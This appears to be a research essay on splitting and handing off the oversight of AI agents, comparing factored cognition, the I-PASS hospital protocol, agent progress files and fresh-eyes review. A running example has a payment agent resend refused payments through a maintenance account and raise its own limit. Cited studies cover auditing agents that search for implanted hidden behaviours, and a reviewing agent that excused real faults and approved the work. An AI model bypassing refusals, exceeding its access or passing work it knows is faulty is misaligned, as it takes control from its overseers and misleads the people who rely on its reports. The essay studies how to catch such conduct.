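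The proposed answer is an overseer more capable than the system it checks and able to see into that system's workings. Its supporters call this a hard problem but see no reason yet to think it hopeless.

### Contracts, companies and very large trees

Critics with experience in business find the idea implausible because people have tried to divide mental work for centuries, with a lot of money at stake, and are often bad at it.

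When a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract, the owner may know little about law and the lawyer little about the business. Each knows things that the other would find important but doesn't think to ask about, so an owner who also knows contract law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. Product designers and programmers have the same problem when they work together.

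Engineers who have worked in teams similarly report that ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to one another, until their understanding of the task overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and a laser specialist who sees only the laser question won't suggest it.

In a very large tree, a worker near the bottom might ignore her question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, the next worker passes it up, whether or not it is true. A tree this large produces many such messages, and the most persuasive ones get furthest, even if no one has bad intentions.

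There are three main replies. The workers in an automated tree would be copies of one model, so they'd have no careers to protect and less reason for office politics. Designers could also work out a detailed method once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And the tree could be far larger than any organisation. After 100 rounds of amplification in which each worker can ask two sub-questions, the model approximates a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ (a million trillion trillion) workers.

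On this view, the results from 103 volunteers taking ten-minute turns are weak evidence of what such a tree could do. Before anyone played, at least one supporter of the approach predicted that ten minutes would be nearly hopeless for one of the harder puzzles. Ought had also deliberately picked difficult tasks.

The small trials don't settle how efficient a large tree would be, but the appeal to size is weak on its own. Organisations seem to get worse at coordinating as they grow, and one could defend almost any failed scheme by saying it would work on a scale nobody has tried. Size also doesn't obviously help with the activists in the film review, because judges who see the same misleading quotation will mostly agree about it, however many there are. Appealing to a better method seems more promising, because a method could at least require somebody to ask for the text surrounding the quotation.

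Somebody also has to find the right questions, which may take most of the effort. People who think about a hard problem for a long time alternate between asking and answering questions, and each answer helps them ask a better one. As a toy model, suppose that every answered question improves a person's understanding by 10%. After 20 questions, her understanding is about seven times what it was at the start, and after 100 it is nearly 14,000 times.

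The numbers are invented, but they show why short working times could be such a handicap. A worker with fifteen minutes has time for only a few rounds of questions, even if her assistants' answers are excellent. She can ask an assistant what to ask next, but answering that well may be about as hard as solving the problem.

This objection is weaker when someone else has already laid out the argument, as in a proof or one of Ought's claim trees, because the reviewer only has to check the steps rather than discover them. But the person or AI system that lays out the argument also chooses what to leave out.

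### A worker who has left the room

People remember much of what they know only when something prompts them. A programmer may believe, not quite correctly, that a Python program runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. The belief does little harm, because as soon as she sees a file path in the code, she remembers that the two systems write paths differently. She couldn't have listed all such exceptions beforehand.

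Similarly, someone in a meeting may sit silently for half an hour until a colleague suggests an idea she tried last week, and then say that it doesn't work. In factored cognition, she would present her report at the start and leave, so if her knowledge became relevant later, nobody would hear about it.

The payment case can go wrong in this way even if the first reviewer is perfectly careful. She would probably remember the two retries when the agent raises its own limit on day four, but by then she has gone home. The fourth reviewer can't find out about the retries by asking questions about day four alone.

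One later version of amplification partly answers the objection by letting workers ask the same assistant further questions. The assistant then keeps what she has learned, but she still speaks only when asked.

### Pooling separate investigations

Early attempts to have language models split questions are now mainly of historical interest, and recent tests are closer to real oversight. In 2019, Ought used GPT-2 to break up questions such as "Where does the river that starts at Shannon Pot end?", look up the parts with Google and combine the answers. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

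*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that Anthropic built to examine other models. One of them, the investigator, can chat with a model, analyse data and use other tools. Researchers gave it a model they had trained to misbehave and asked it to find out what was wrong and why.

TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* reports that a single investigation found the root cause 10% to 13% of the time. This rose to 42% when a "super-agent" combined the findings of several investigations.

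This large improvement came from fresh investigators whose work someone else combined. But each investigator worked on the whole question, so the result is better evidence for redundancy than for splitting a judgement. For the payment agent, the equivalent would be five reviewers who each read all five days of logs.

The gain is about what simple repetition would give. If each investigation succeeds 13% of the time, independently of the others, four of them have a 43% chance of at least one success. With a 10% success rate, five investigations have a 41% chance. This calculation assumes that the super-agent always recognises the right finding, which is far from certain.

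*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that success in this test also depended on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and on a search through the model's training data. An investigator without them would presumably have missed the same things on every attempt.

These agents are more than a year old, and Anthropic used them on the Claude 4 models, so current agents may do much better. In 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models in which researchers had implanted hidden behaviours, because there was no standard way to compare such agents. The AuditBench paper describes basic questions, such as which tools are worth using, as still open.

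### People who judge pieces of a task

Two 2026 studies tested dividing judgement between people and AI more directly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answer them all and state its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined the answers into a final one.

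They tried this on the questions where the model had been least sure of itself. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Type of question | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension on long texts | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions | +18 |
| Looking up facts | +10 |
| Detecting deception, three datasets | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

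The test set had only 122 questions across all these types, so the exact figures could easily change. On the reading questions, people answered 0.5% of the subtasks, so most of that gain can't have come from human judgement.

The result for deception matters most for oversight, and it came from how the model chose subtasks. When a conversation was about gardening, the model split it into subtasks about gardening advice, and none of them covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The answers to the subtasks could all be correct and, when combined, still be irrelevant to what the overseer wanted to know.

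Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this in a larger study, with 3,957 questions on safety-related tasks and 35,613 judgements from 416 people. In their version, the model (this time Gemini) first writes out the overall objective and how each subtask bears on it. It fills in the answers it is confident about, which people can edit, and leaves the rest blank. It can also split unresolved subtasks further.

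Groups of three people who voted on each question got 62.5% right without help and 64.5% with the subtasks. The gain came from the questions that Gemini got right when it worked alone, where accuracy rose by 11.5 points. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Gemini was wrong on about 1,450 questions, so unassisted people would have corrected roughly 520 of its errors and assisted people about 315. For an overseer, this loss outweighs the gain in average accuracy, which came only from people agreeing with Gemini more often. People add little by agreeing with a model when it is right. When they judged detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

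One likely reason is that people had few subtasks left to answer. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none open. People were mostly reading finished answers rather than answering self-contained questions afresh. Xu and colleagues didn't find this lopsided pattern with their subtasks, though their study was much smaller.

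Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the changes. They also chose tasks that are hard for models, so people had to correct difficult errors. Still, the catch rates are far too low for a tall tree. If someone catches 22% of wrong answers, errors grow from one level to the next even with only two sub-questions per person. They would also grow at the unassisted rate of 36%.

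## Structured handoff protocols

Hospitals usually hand over a patient's care as a whole and try to improve the handoff, rather than splitting each judgement into small questions. Their main tool is the structured protocol, which sets out what every handoff must contain and how the receiver confirms it.

A list helps people remember what to pass on, so a tired doctor who has to fill in a line for allergies is less likely to leave them out. A list can also make clear who is responsible for a task, such as checking the potassium, and when it is due. If the receiver has to repeat the main points, the sender finds out at once whether they were understood. At Continental Express, a mechanic told a colleague about the loose screws, but the colleague, who might have remembered the conversation if he'd had to repeat it back, later didn't.

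But reviewers can only put in a list what they have understood. A reviewer who thinks the payment agent's two retries are routine can fill in every line honestly and still not mention the retries.

### The five parts of I-PASS

Two Boston paediatricians, Christopher Landrigan and Amy Starmer, created I-PASS, the best-studied protocol. According to Harvard Medical School, they had noticed that hospitals taught junior doctors a set format for presenting patients on ward rounds but not at shift changes. The name stands for the five parts of a handoff. The sender covers the first four in speech and in writing, and the receiver does the fifth.

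The sender starts with illness severity, calling the patient stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who could get worse. The receiver then knows how closely to listen to the rest.

The patient summary covers who the patient is, why she is in hospital, what has happened so far and what the plan is. For example, a six-year-old came in yesterday with an asthma attack, now needs her inhaler every three hours, and should need it only every four hours by morning.

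The action list gives the tasks for the coming shift, such as listening to the girl's chest at midnight. If there are none, the sender has to say "nothing to do". A blank line could mean that there are no tasks or that the sender forgot to list them, whereas somebody can check the statement "nothing to do".

Situation awareness and contingency plans cover what might go wrong and what to do about it, preferably in an if-then sentence such as "If she needs the inhaler more than every two hours, call intensive care." The night doctor then doesn't have to come up with a plan for a child she has never met.

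In the last step, synthesis, the receiver sums up the main points and asks questions while the sender can still correct her. Ordinary handoffs often include a summary and some tasks, but contingency plans and synthesis were uncommon in hospitals before I-PASS. Pilots and nuclear plant operators have long read critical messages back to each other.

SBAR, an older and shorter protocol, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. For example, a nurse who calls a doctor at night because a patient's blood pressure is dropping says what is happening, gives the relevant history, says what she thinks is wrong and asks for what she wants done. SBAR focuses on one problem that the caller has already noticed. It has no step for problems that might come up later or for a reply from the receiver, so it works well for raising an alarm but less well for handing over responsibility for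 a twelve-hour shift.

### The payment agent in I-PASS form

Suppose the first reviewer of the payment agent finds the two retries suspicious. Her note might look like this:

| Part | Note on day one |
|---|---|
| Severity | Watcher. The agent can keep running, but its use of accounts needs attention. |
| Summary | The agent pays suppliers and sent 300 commands today. The system refused two payments, and the agent resent them from a maintenance account. |
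| Action list | Day-two reviewer: ask finance by noon whether the agent may use that account. |
| Contingency plan | Until finance says yes, the agent must pay only from its own account and set refused payments aside. If it uses the maintenance account again, stop it. |
| Synthesis | The day-two reviewer writes back: "I'm asking finance by noon, and I stop the agent if it touches the maintenance account before they agree." |

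This would probably prevent the trouble on day four, as long as the second and third reviewers copy the contingency plan into their own notes. It also contains all four parts of a binding finding. When Sun and colleagues restored those parts to damaged notes, doing so stopped every forbidden action.

Suppose she thinks the retries are routine. She writes: "Stable. Paid 40 invoices. Nothing to do. No problems expected." The second reviewer repeats this back perfectly. This note is useless on day four, but an auditor who checks notes for the five parts would give it full marks, just like the first version.

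The company could add a line where the reviewer lists every command the agent sent from another account. That list would include the retries even if the reviewer saw nothing odd in them. But somebody has to think of adding the line beforehand, and the next problem will probably need a different one.

Synthesis also requires the sender to be present. At Texas City, the operator who had filled the tower left before the day shift arrived, so nobody there could have corrected a wrong summary.

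### Nine children's hospitals

The main evidence for I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harm | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm fell by 30%, which is about one fewer harmed patient for every 70 admissions. Handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

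The researchers compared each hospital's errors before and after it introduced I-PASS. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. Research nurses searched for errors in charts, incident reports and daily surveys of junior doctors. The nurses knew which period they were in, but the two doctors who classified each incident didn't know which period it came from.

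The study had no control hospitals, so something else that changed over the same year could explain the improvement. Non-preventable harm, such as an allergic reaction in a child with no known allergy, provides a partial check. It should also have fallen if patients in the second period had been less ill or if the nurses had looked for harm less carefully, but it barely changed.

This comparison is clever, but it can't rule out the effect of another safety programme introduced in the same year, which would also reduce only preventable harm. The number of non-preventable events was small, roughly 165 before and 146 after, so a moderate general decline could have gone unnoticed. Before discussing their differences, the two doctors agreed on whether harm was preventable in only 72% of cases.

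The results also varied a lot between hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine. At two of the others they rose slightly, though by no more than chance could explain. About two-thirds of the overall fall came from two hospitals that started with 54 and 56 errors per 100 admissions, while no other hospital started above 26. Perhaps these two had the most room to improve, or perhaps their error rates were temporarily high and would have fallen anyway.

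Handoffs became more complete at all nine hospitals, including the three with no clear fall in errors. So a hospital can follow the protocol well without becoming measurably safer. Medication errors, the largest group, hardly changed, while errors in history-taking and examination fell from 43 to zero. Better handoffs could reduce those errors, but a drop to zero suggests that staff may also have recorded or classified them differently.

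It isn't clear which part of the programme worked, because the hospitals introduced everything together. Doctors got the five-part format, a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, a computer module and new forms. Senior doctors learned to watch handoffs and give feedback, and the hospitals ran a campaign with a logo and posters. The improvement may have come mostly from the forms, or from junior doctors taking more care when a senior colleague was watching with a checklist.

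This limits what other fields can take from the study. A company that gives its AI reviewers a five-part template has copied only the easiest part of the programme, and the study did not test that part alone.

### A survey at 32 hospitals

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports on the programme's use in 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals, with adult patients as well as children. The hospitals received less support than in the first study, but each still had outside mentors for about 18 months.

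The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always included all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. Reported harm fell by 47%. Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3.

These figures come from a monthly survey that asked junior doctors how many of their recent patients had come to harm because of a problematic handoff. To report such a case, a doctor had to notice the harm, trace it to the handoff and remember it.

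Training could also change doctors' survey answers without changing how much harm occurred. Doctors who have just learned a better method may stop blaming handoffs when something goes wrong, or they may become more alert to bad handoffs, which would bias the answers the other way. The doctors knew when the programme had started, and about four in ten surveys were not returned.

The baseline comes from only 245 survey replies, each covering two to four weeks. At 1.7 major events a year, that is about 16 to 32 events in total, so the baseline is weak. The figure for minor harm is more reliable because there were about ten times as many events.

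The 47% also measures something different from the 30% in the earlier study, which counted all preventable harm. The survey counted only harm that doctors blamed on a handoff. If handoffs caused half of all preventable harm, cutting handoff harm by 47% would cut total preventable harm by about 24%. Harvard Medical School's article doesn't mention that the survey was limited to handoff harm, and describes the result as a fall of nearly half in adverse events.

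Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. Starmer and colleagues designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no connection to the company analysed the data. Even so, a similar fall in a study by people with no stake in the programme would be reassuring.

### Trials that found no change in harm

The most rigorous independent test of I-PASS found no reduction in preventable harm. Six children's intensive-care units in Argentina switched to a Spanish version in random order between July 2018 and May 2019. Staff reviewed 1,465 patient records for signs of harm. The rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 patient days both before and after the switch.

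The matching numbers make the result look more decisive than it is. The margin of error runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, which narrowly rules out the 30% fall found in the nine hospitals, but not a smaller one. The researchers had planned for a much bigger drop, from 12% to 4.5%. Some units had used the protocol for only four months when the trial ended.

In a similar trial in eight intensive-care units at two teaching hospitals, clinicians felt unprepared after 7.2% of handoffs, down from 10.2%. Patients didn't leave intensive care any sooner or need less time on a ventilator.

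Defenders of I-PASS give three reasons not to worry about these results. Intensive-care staff are careful anyway, so their handoffs may cause little harm. Hospitals run many safety programmes at once, which makes the effect of any one hard to see. And staff waiting their turn in a trial may hear about the protocol and start improving early.

The first reason seems fair. The last doesn't fit the results from Argentina very well, where doctors included most items in far less than half of their handoffs before the switch and some items in more than 90% afterwards. If other programmes can hide the effect of I-PASS, they can also cause a fall in errors that is wrongly attributed to I-PASS.

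Smaller studies mostly measure only the handoff itself. *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* reports fuller handoffs on one children's ward with no increase in average length, but the researchers couldn't measure errors. Omer, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality* that doctors at a Sudanese hospital mentioned pending tests and treatments in 15% of handovers before training and in all of them afterwards. That result comes from questionnaires that 13 doctors filled in about their own handovers, roughly a week after the training.

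A week is too short to tell whether a habit will last. The 32-hospital study is somewhat encouraging because compliance was still rising in the second half of the year after the launch, but senior doctors were still watching and mentors were still sending monthly reports. According to Harvard Medical School, the hospitals were still using I-PASS a year after the study ended, though this doesn't show how well they were using it.

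*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports that orthopaedic surgeons at another hospital kept up the overall quality of their handoffs but filled in the contingency plan less and less often. They also labelled only 1.6% of patients as watchers, which is probably too few. The decline in contingency plans may be harmless, since most patients recover from orthopaedic surgery without trouble. It is still discouraging, because in the payment case the contingency plan contains the instruction for the fourth reviewer to stop the agent. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* leaves open whether experienced doctors will keep using the protocol.

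Together, these studies show fairly clearly that I-PASS makes handoffs more complete. It probably also reduces harm on some general children's wards, but the size of that effect is uncertain, and there is little sign of it in intensive care.

### Notes for an interrupted programmer

Researchers can test notes between AI agents more cleanly because they can freeze the work and hand the same half-finished job to several successors. *Handoff Debt* does this with 75 real software problems that each take a person between 15 minutes and four hours.

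An agent running on Qwen, an open model, started each problem. The researchers interrupted it after its first change to the code, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test, if it got that far. This gave 181 interruption points. Each of three successor models took over from every point four times, once with each kind of handover: the project's files alone, or the files with the predecessor's full history, a free-form note, or a structured note. That made 724 takeovers per model.

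A program filled in some lines of the structured note, such as the last test result, directly from the logs, and Qwen wrote the rest.

The table gives the median number of steps the successor took (each action and each result counts as one) and the share of problems it solved.

| Handover | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 steps, 46.4% | 49 steps, 42.5% | 175 steps, 34.3% |
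| Full history | 41 steps, 52.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 73 steps, 49.2% |
| Free note | 53 steps, 51.4% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% |
| Structured note | 55 steps, 50.8% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Any information about the earlier work reduced the number of steps by between 20% and 59%. The reduction held up when the researchers repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each. The effect on success was smaller. The full history improved success for all three models by more than chance would explain, but the notes did so only for Devstral.

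Structuring the notes made almost no difference overall. For every model, the number of problems solved with free and structured notes differed by at most two out of 181, and successors took slightly fewer steps with the free notes. This fits Liu's finding that a ledger of confirmed and open questions didn't reduce the loss in a relay.

Structured notes may help at some points of interruption and hurt at others. When the interruption came just after a test result, all three successors solved more problems with the structured note. When it came after the first change to the code, before any test, all three did better with the free note. A form with a line for test results is presumably more useful when there is a result to record. But the differences are only one to six problems out of 75, and all three successors read the same notes, so their results are not independent.

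The structured note helped in some cases and not in others. In one, it named the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the partial fix, and only the successor with that note succeeded. In another, the form left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor with the structured note failed while those with the free note or the full history succeeded.

A good part of the notes' benefit came from leaving finished work intact. The predecessor had already solved the problem at 61 of the interruption points. Devstral broke 14 of those solutions when it had only the files, compared with one with a free note and four with a structured note. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra problems it solved with free notes and 10 of the 19 with structured notes. On unfinished problems, Gemma solved one or two fewer with notes than without.

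For oversight, saving effort is useful but less important than catching the right problem. In these tasks, the successor can run tests to check whether the note was right, which is impossible in most reviews, such as a review of payment logs. Even with those tests and a prompt telling them to treat the note as history to verify, some successors followed a predecessor's wrong idea too far. All three successors are small open models, so stronger ones may make better use of either kind of note.

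### Progress files and checklists

AI developers have developed something like a protocol for agents that work for hours or days. In a design Anthropic published in November 2025, the first agent takes a request such as "build a chat app" and creates a list of features, a progress file, a set-up script and a version history of the code. Later agents read these, work on one feature and update the files. The list records whether each feature passes its tests. According to a talk on the AI Engineer conference site, the team kept the list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

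Anthropic advises developers to record test results in a structured file, with entries such as "passing", "failing" and "not started", and general progress in free text. That seems sensible given the *Handoff Debt* results, where the form did better once there was a test result to record.

Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes a progress file for an agent that spent several days writing a program to model the afterglow of the Big Bang. The file should hold the current status, finished tasks, known limitations, accuracy at key points, and failed approaches and why each one failed. Without a record of the failures, later sessions try the same approaches again. One sample entry records that a method was unsuitable for the equations and lists the method that replaced it.

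The I-PASS handoff protocol has no item for failed approaches, and an investigator would want one. A reviewer who spent an hour ruling out a theory can save the next reviewer that hour by recording it. But if she was wrong to rule it out, her note can mislead the next reviewer, so it also has to include her reason.

The nearest thing to synthesis by the receiver is a step that Anthropic calls a sprint contract. Before any coding starts, the agent that will write the code proposes what to build and how to test it. The agent that will check the code reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree, so they can discover a misunderstanding before the work begins. One contract had 27 criteria for a single part of a video-game editor.

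Even with a detailed contract, the checking agent was a poor judge in early runs. It found real faults, then rationalized them as minor and approved the work anyway. Its instructions had to be rewritten several times before an engineer found its grading reasonable. Dismissing a real fault is a worse failure for a reviewer than forgetting an item, and a longer checklist wouldn't obviously prevent it.

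Developers have measured much less than they have recommended. Mishra-Sharma's agent got within 1% of a standard program's results, but he doesn't describe a run without the progress file. The engineer at Anthropic compared the full arrangement with a single agent on the video-game editor. The full arrangement cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that worked, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. That was one run of each, and the full arrangement also had a planning agent, a checking agent and a much more ambitious design. As with I-PASS, this comparison doesn't show how much the handoff files contributed.

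The engineer then tried to simplify the arrangement by removing many parts at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the division into sprints, but without the planning agent the finished applications had fewer features. Hospitals could in principle test I-PASS the same way, by giving some wards the forms without the training.

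The advice keeps changing. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* now recommends giving models fewer fixed rules and more room for judgement, and says that separate memory tools now do some of what a single instruction file used to do. This may well suit a model that knows what matters, but Anthropic also points out that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

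## Giving the next reviewer the record, a conversation or a fresh start

Even with a good form, the reviewer filling it in has to decide what to include. An organisation can rely less on that decision by letting the next reviewer read the record or question the previous reviewer, or by deliberately keeping earlier views from her.

| What the next reviewer gets | What it restores | What it costs |
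|---|---|---|
| The record | Facts and evidence that the note left out | Reading time, and more text in which to overlook something |
| A conversation | A check that she has understood, and a chance to ask | Both people have to be free at once, and nobody can reread it later |
| A fresh start | A judgement that earlier views haven't influenced | Repeated work, and missing context |

### Full histories and condensed reports

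In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice about what AI agents should pass to one another. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, called its post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its first principle, according to the notes in *Cognition / Devin*, is that agents should share the full history of their work, because an agent that gets only a message about its own piece has no record of what the others have already decided.

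Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* retells Cognition's example of agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. The background comes out looking like Super Mario Bros., and the bird moves nothing like the one in the game. If both agents get the full original task, the pieces become recognisable but have different visual styles, because neither agent can see what the other is making. Each makes small decisions that it never writes down, and those decisions conflict.

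Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out sub-agents to search, and each returns only a summary of its findings. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test. It suits jobs like finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which takes about a hundred independent look-ups.

The 90.2% figure comes from comparing Anthropic's system with a single agent, not with a version where the sub-agents passed on everything they had read, so it doesn't show that condensed reports are better than full histories. The system also used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on one browsing benchmark the number of tokens alone explained about 80% of the variation in results.

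Chase (2025), in *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, thinks the two companies mostly agree. Several agents can read at once without interfering with each other, but agents that write at once produce pieces that don't fit together. Anthropic's system has one agent write the final report.

Floyd's test for splitting up work is whether a worker can finish one piece without knowing what another worker decided. This is a better test than whether the work is mostly reading, as oversight is. The payment agent's logs fail a version of Floyd's test even though the reviewers only read them, because day four's entry makes sense only alongside day one's.

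Both companies have since changed their approach. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had put a few multi-agent arrangements into Devin after all. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises them. One agent still does all the writing, and the others review or advise. A small model that calls a stronger one for advice sends its full history, but Cognition deliberately gives the agent that reviews finished code none of the coding agent's history.

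Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with a lead agent and sub-agents for most uses, but warns that critical details often get lost after several handoffs. When one sub-agent finds something another needs, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass it on. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* adds that developers often use several agents where one would do better.

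None of these posts directly compares full histories with condensed reports. The closest evidence comes from Liu's small worlds, where fresh agents with the full record did about as well as the original agent, and from *Handoff Debt*, where successors solved more problems with the full history than with either kind of note. So when the record is short enough to read, reading it seems better than relying on a condensed report.

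Longer records are harder for models to use. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. In one test, the models answered questions about earlier conversations clearly better when they saw only the few hundred relevant tokens than when they saw the whole history of about 113,000.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on longer inputs even when they could recite all the relevant evidence. Distraction and poor searching therefore don't fully explain the decline. Models did better when they first copied out that evidence and then answered from the copy.

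Both studies used models that are now old. In 2026, Anchan and Sen saw a similar decline with their ledgers, but they used a small open model, so it isn't clear how much the best current models lose.

The short version in *Context Rot* also had an advantage that no real note has, because the researchers knew the question when they cut the text down. This favors keeping the record and letting the next reviewer search it. She knows her question, so she can pick out and read a few hundred tokens instead of a hundred thousand. But she has to think of what to search for.

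### What a conversation can check

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan explain how two people establish that one has understood the other, a process they call grounding. After the speaker says something, both look for evidence that the listener has understood it, such as a nod, an "uh-huh" or a reply that makes sense. They go on when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their present purpose.

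Suppose the first reviewer of the payment agent tells the second that the agent resent two refused payments from a maintenance account. The second replies that finance must have cleared the account, and the first says she never asked finance. His reply shows her what he misunderstood, so she can correct it in a few seconds.

If he had read the same sentence in a note, he could have made the same assumption and nobody would have found out. The writer of a note has finished before the reader starts, so she can't see how he interprets it. She can try to anticipate his misunderstandings and address them, but that makes the note longer and she will miss some.

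Writing has advantages over speech. Clark and Brennan point out that the writer of a letter can revise it before sending it, and the reader can reread it. If the first two reviewers settle everything by phone, the third has nothing to read. In Bhabra's experiment, nearly all the facts that doctors passed on by speech alone were lost after five handoffs.

*Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) is the best-known attempt to link conversation at handoffs to later errors. The study covered 200 handovers between hospital nurses and looked for treatment errors in the following shift. Documentation was missing from nearly half of the patients' files, and dosages had discrepancies in 23% of cases. Treatment errors were less common when the incoming nurses took an active part in the handover, for example by getting the update face to face and asking questions.

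This doesn't prove that the questions prevented the errors, because the nurses weren't randomly assigned to talk or not. Nurses on a well-run ward may both ask more questions and make fewer mistakes. But the gaps in the files still matter for the choice between the record and a conversation, because a nurse who relied on the record would often have found nothing there, while her colleague might still have remembered.

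Expecting a conversation can also improve the work being reviewed. In *Electronic versus Face-to-Face Review*, Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004) ran an experiment in which some auditors expected to discuss their work with a superior in person and others expected a superior's comments by computer. Those who expected a meeting made better judgements, felt more accountable and relied less on the previous year's audit papers, but they were less efficient.

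It's hard to know whether anything like this applies to AI agents. Unlike a model, an auditor who has done sloppy work has to talk face to face with someone who has noticed.

Talking also doesn't reliably bring out what only one person knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts that the others didn't, and these settled the choice in favour of the right option.

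Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents either never mentioned what only they knew or gave way once the others seemed to agree. Psychologists have found much the same in groups of people.

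A meeting of the five payment reviewers could easily go this way. All five have seen the agent pay ordinary invoices, but only one has seen the two retries. She would have to bring them up unprompted and then keep defending her concern to four colleagues who had found nothing odd.

Open questions probably help. According to ZenML, Cognition found that when one model consults another, a broad question such as "what should I do?" works better than a narrow one, and that it helps when the adviser raises matters nobody asked about. The fourth reviewer could ask her colleague what else the agent has done from other accounts, or what the colleague remembers about it, rather than whether day one went well.

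AI reviewers have a clear advantage here because a company can save a reviewer's session and reopen it on day four to ask questions, whereas a person may be asleep or on holiday. But the reopened session has to work from its old context, so the problems of long text return.

Grounding is also limited because, however many questions the listener asks, it establishes only that they have understood what the speaker said. Two people can understand each other perfectly and still be talking about the wrong thing.

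### Fresh eyes

Losing some context can also help a reviewer, despite the problems described so far, because knowing what earlier reviewers thought may change what she notices.

Anaesthetists often relieve one another during long operations. The engineer Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues studied these changeovers in *Critical Incidents Associated With Intraoperative Exchanges of Anesthesia Personnel* (1982), using about a thousand reports of preventable errors and equipment failures. In 28 incidents, the relief anaesthetist discovered an error or its cause. In 10, the changeover contributed to the problem.

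Someone who has watched a patient's blood pressure drift down over two hours may have got used to it, while a newcomer sees only that it is low. The newcomer also has to check the equipment and drugs before taking responsibility for them.

People could report only the incidents they had noticed. A newcomer who finds an error has necessarily noticed it, but a fact lost in the changeover might never have come to anyone's attention. The numbers therefore don't establish that there were nearly three catches for every mistake.

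Forensic science has better evidence that context can change an expert's judgement. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners didn't recognise the prints and were told, falsely, that they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Only one examiner called the prints a match again. Three said they came from different people, and one couldn't decide.

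The sample was only five people, and the false story was about as strong as such a story could be. But the prints hadn't changed, and the examiners had learned only what somebody else had concluded.

Some forensic laboratories respond by controlling the order in which an analyst receives information. Krane and colleagues propose this for DNA in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). A crime scene sample may contain DNA from several people, with faint signals that could be real or noise. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may accept the faint signals that fit it and dismiss the others. Under their proposal, she interprets the sample and writes down her reading before she sees the suspect's profile.

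Dror and others later extended this to fingerprints and other comparisons, in a method called linear sequential unmasking. The method delays information until after the analyst's first reading. She can still revise that reading once she has seen more, but she has to document the change.

That difference matters more in oversight than in a laboratory. A fingerprint examiner never needs to know whether a suspect has confessed, because a confession has no bearing on whether two prints match. But a doctor needs to know that her patient has kidney disease before she reacts to a creatinine result. Withholding everything from her would protect her from her colleagues' mistakes but cause many new ones.

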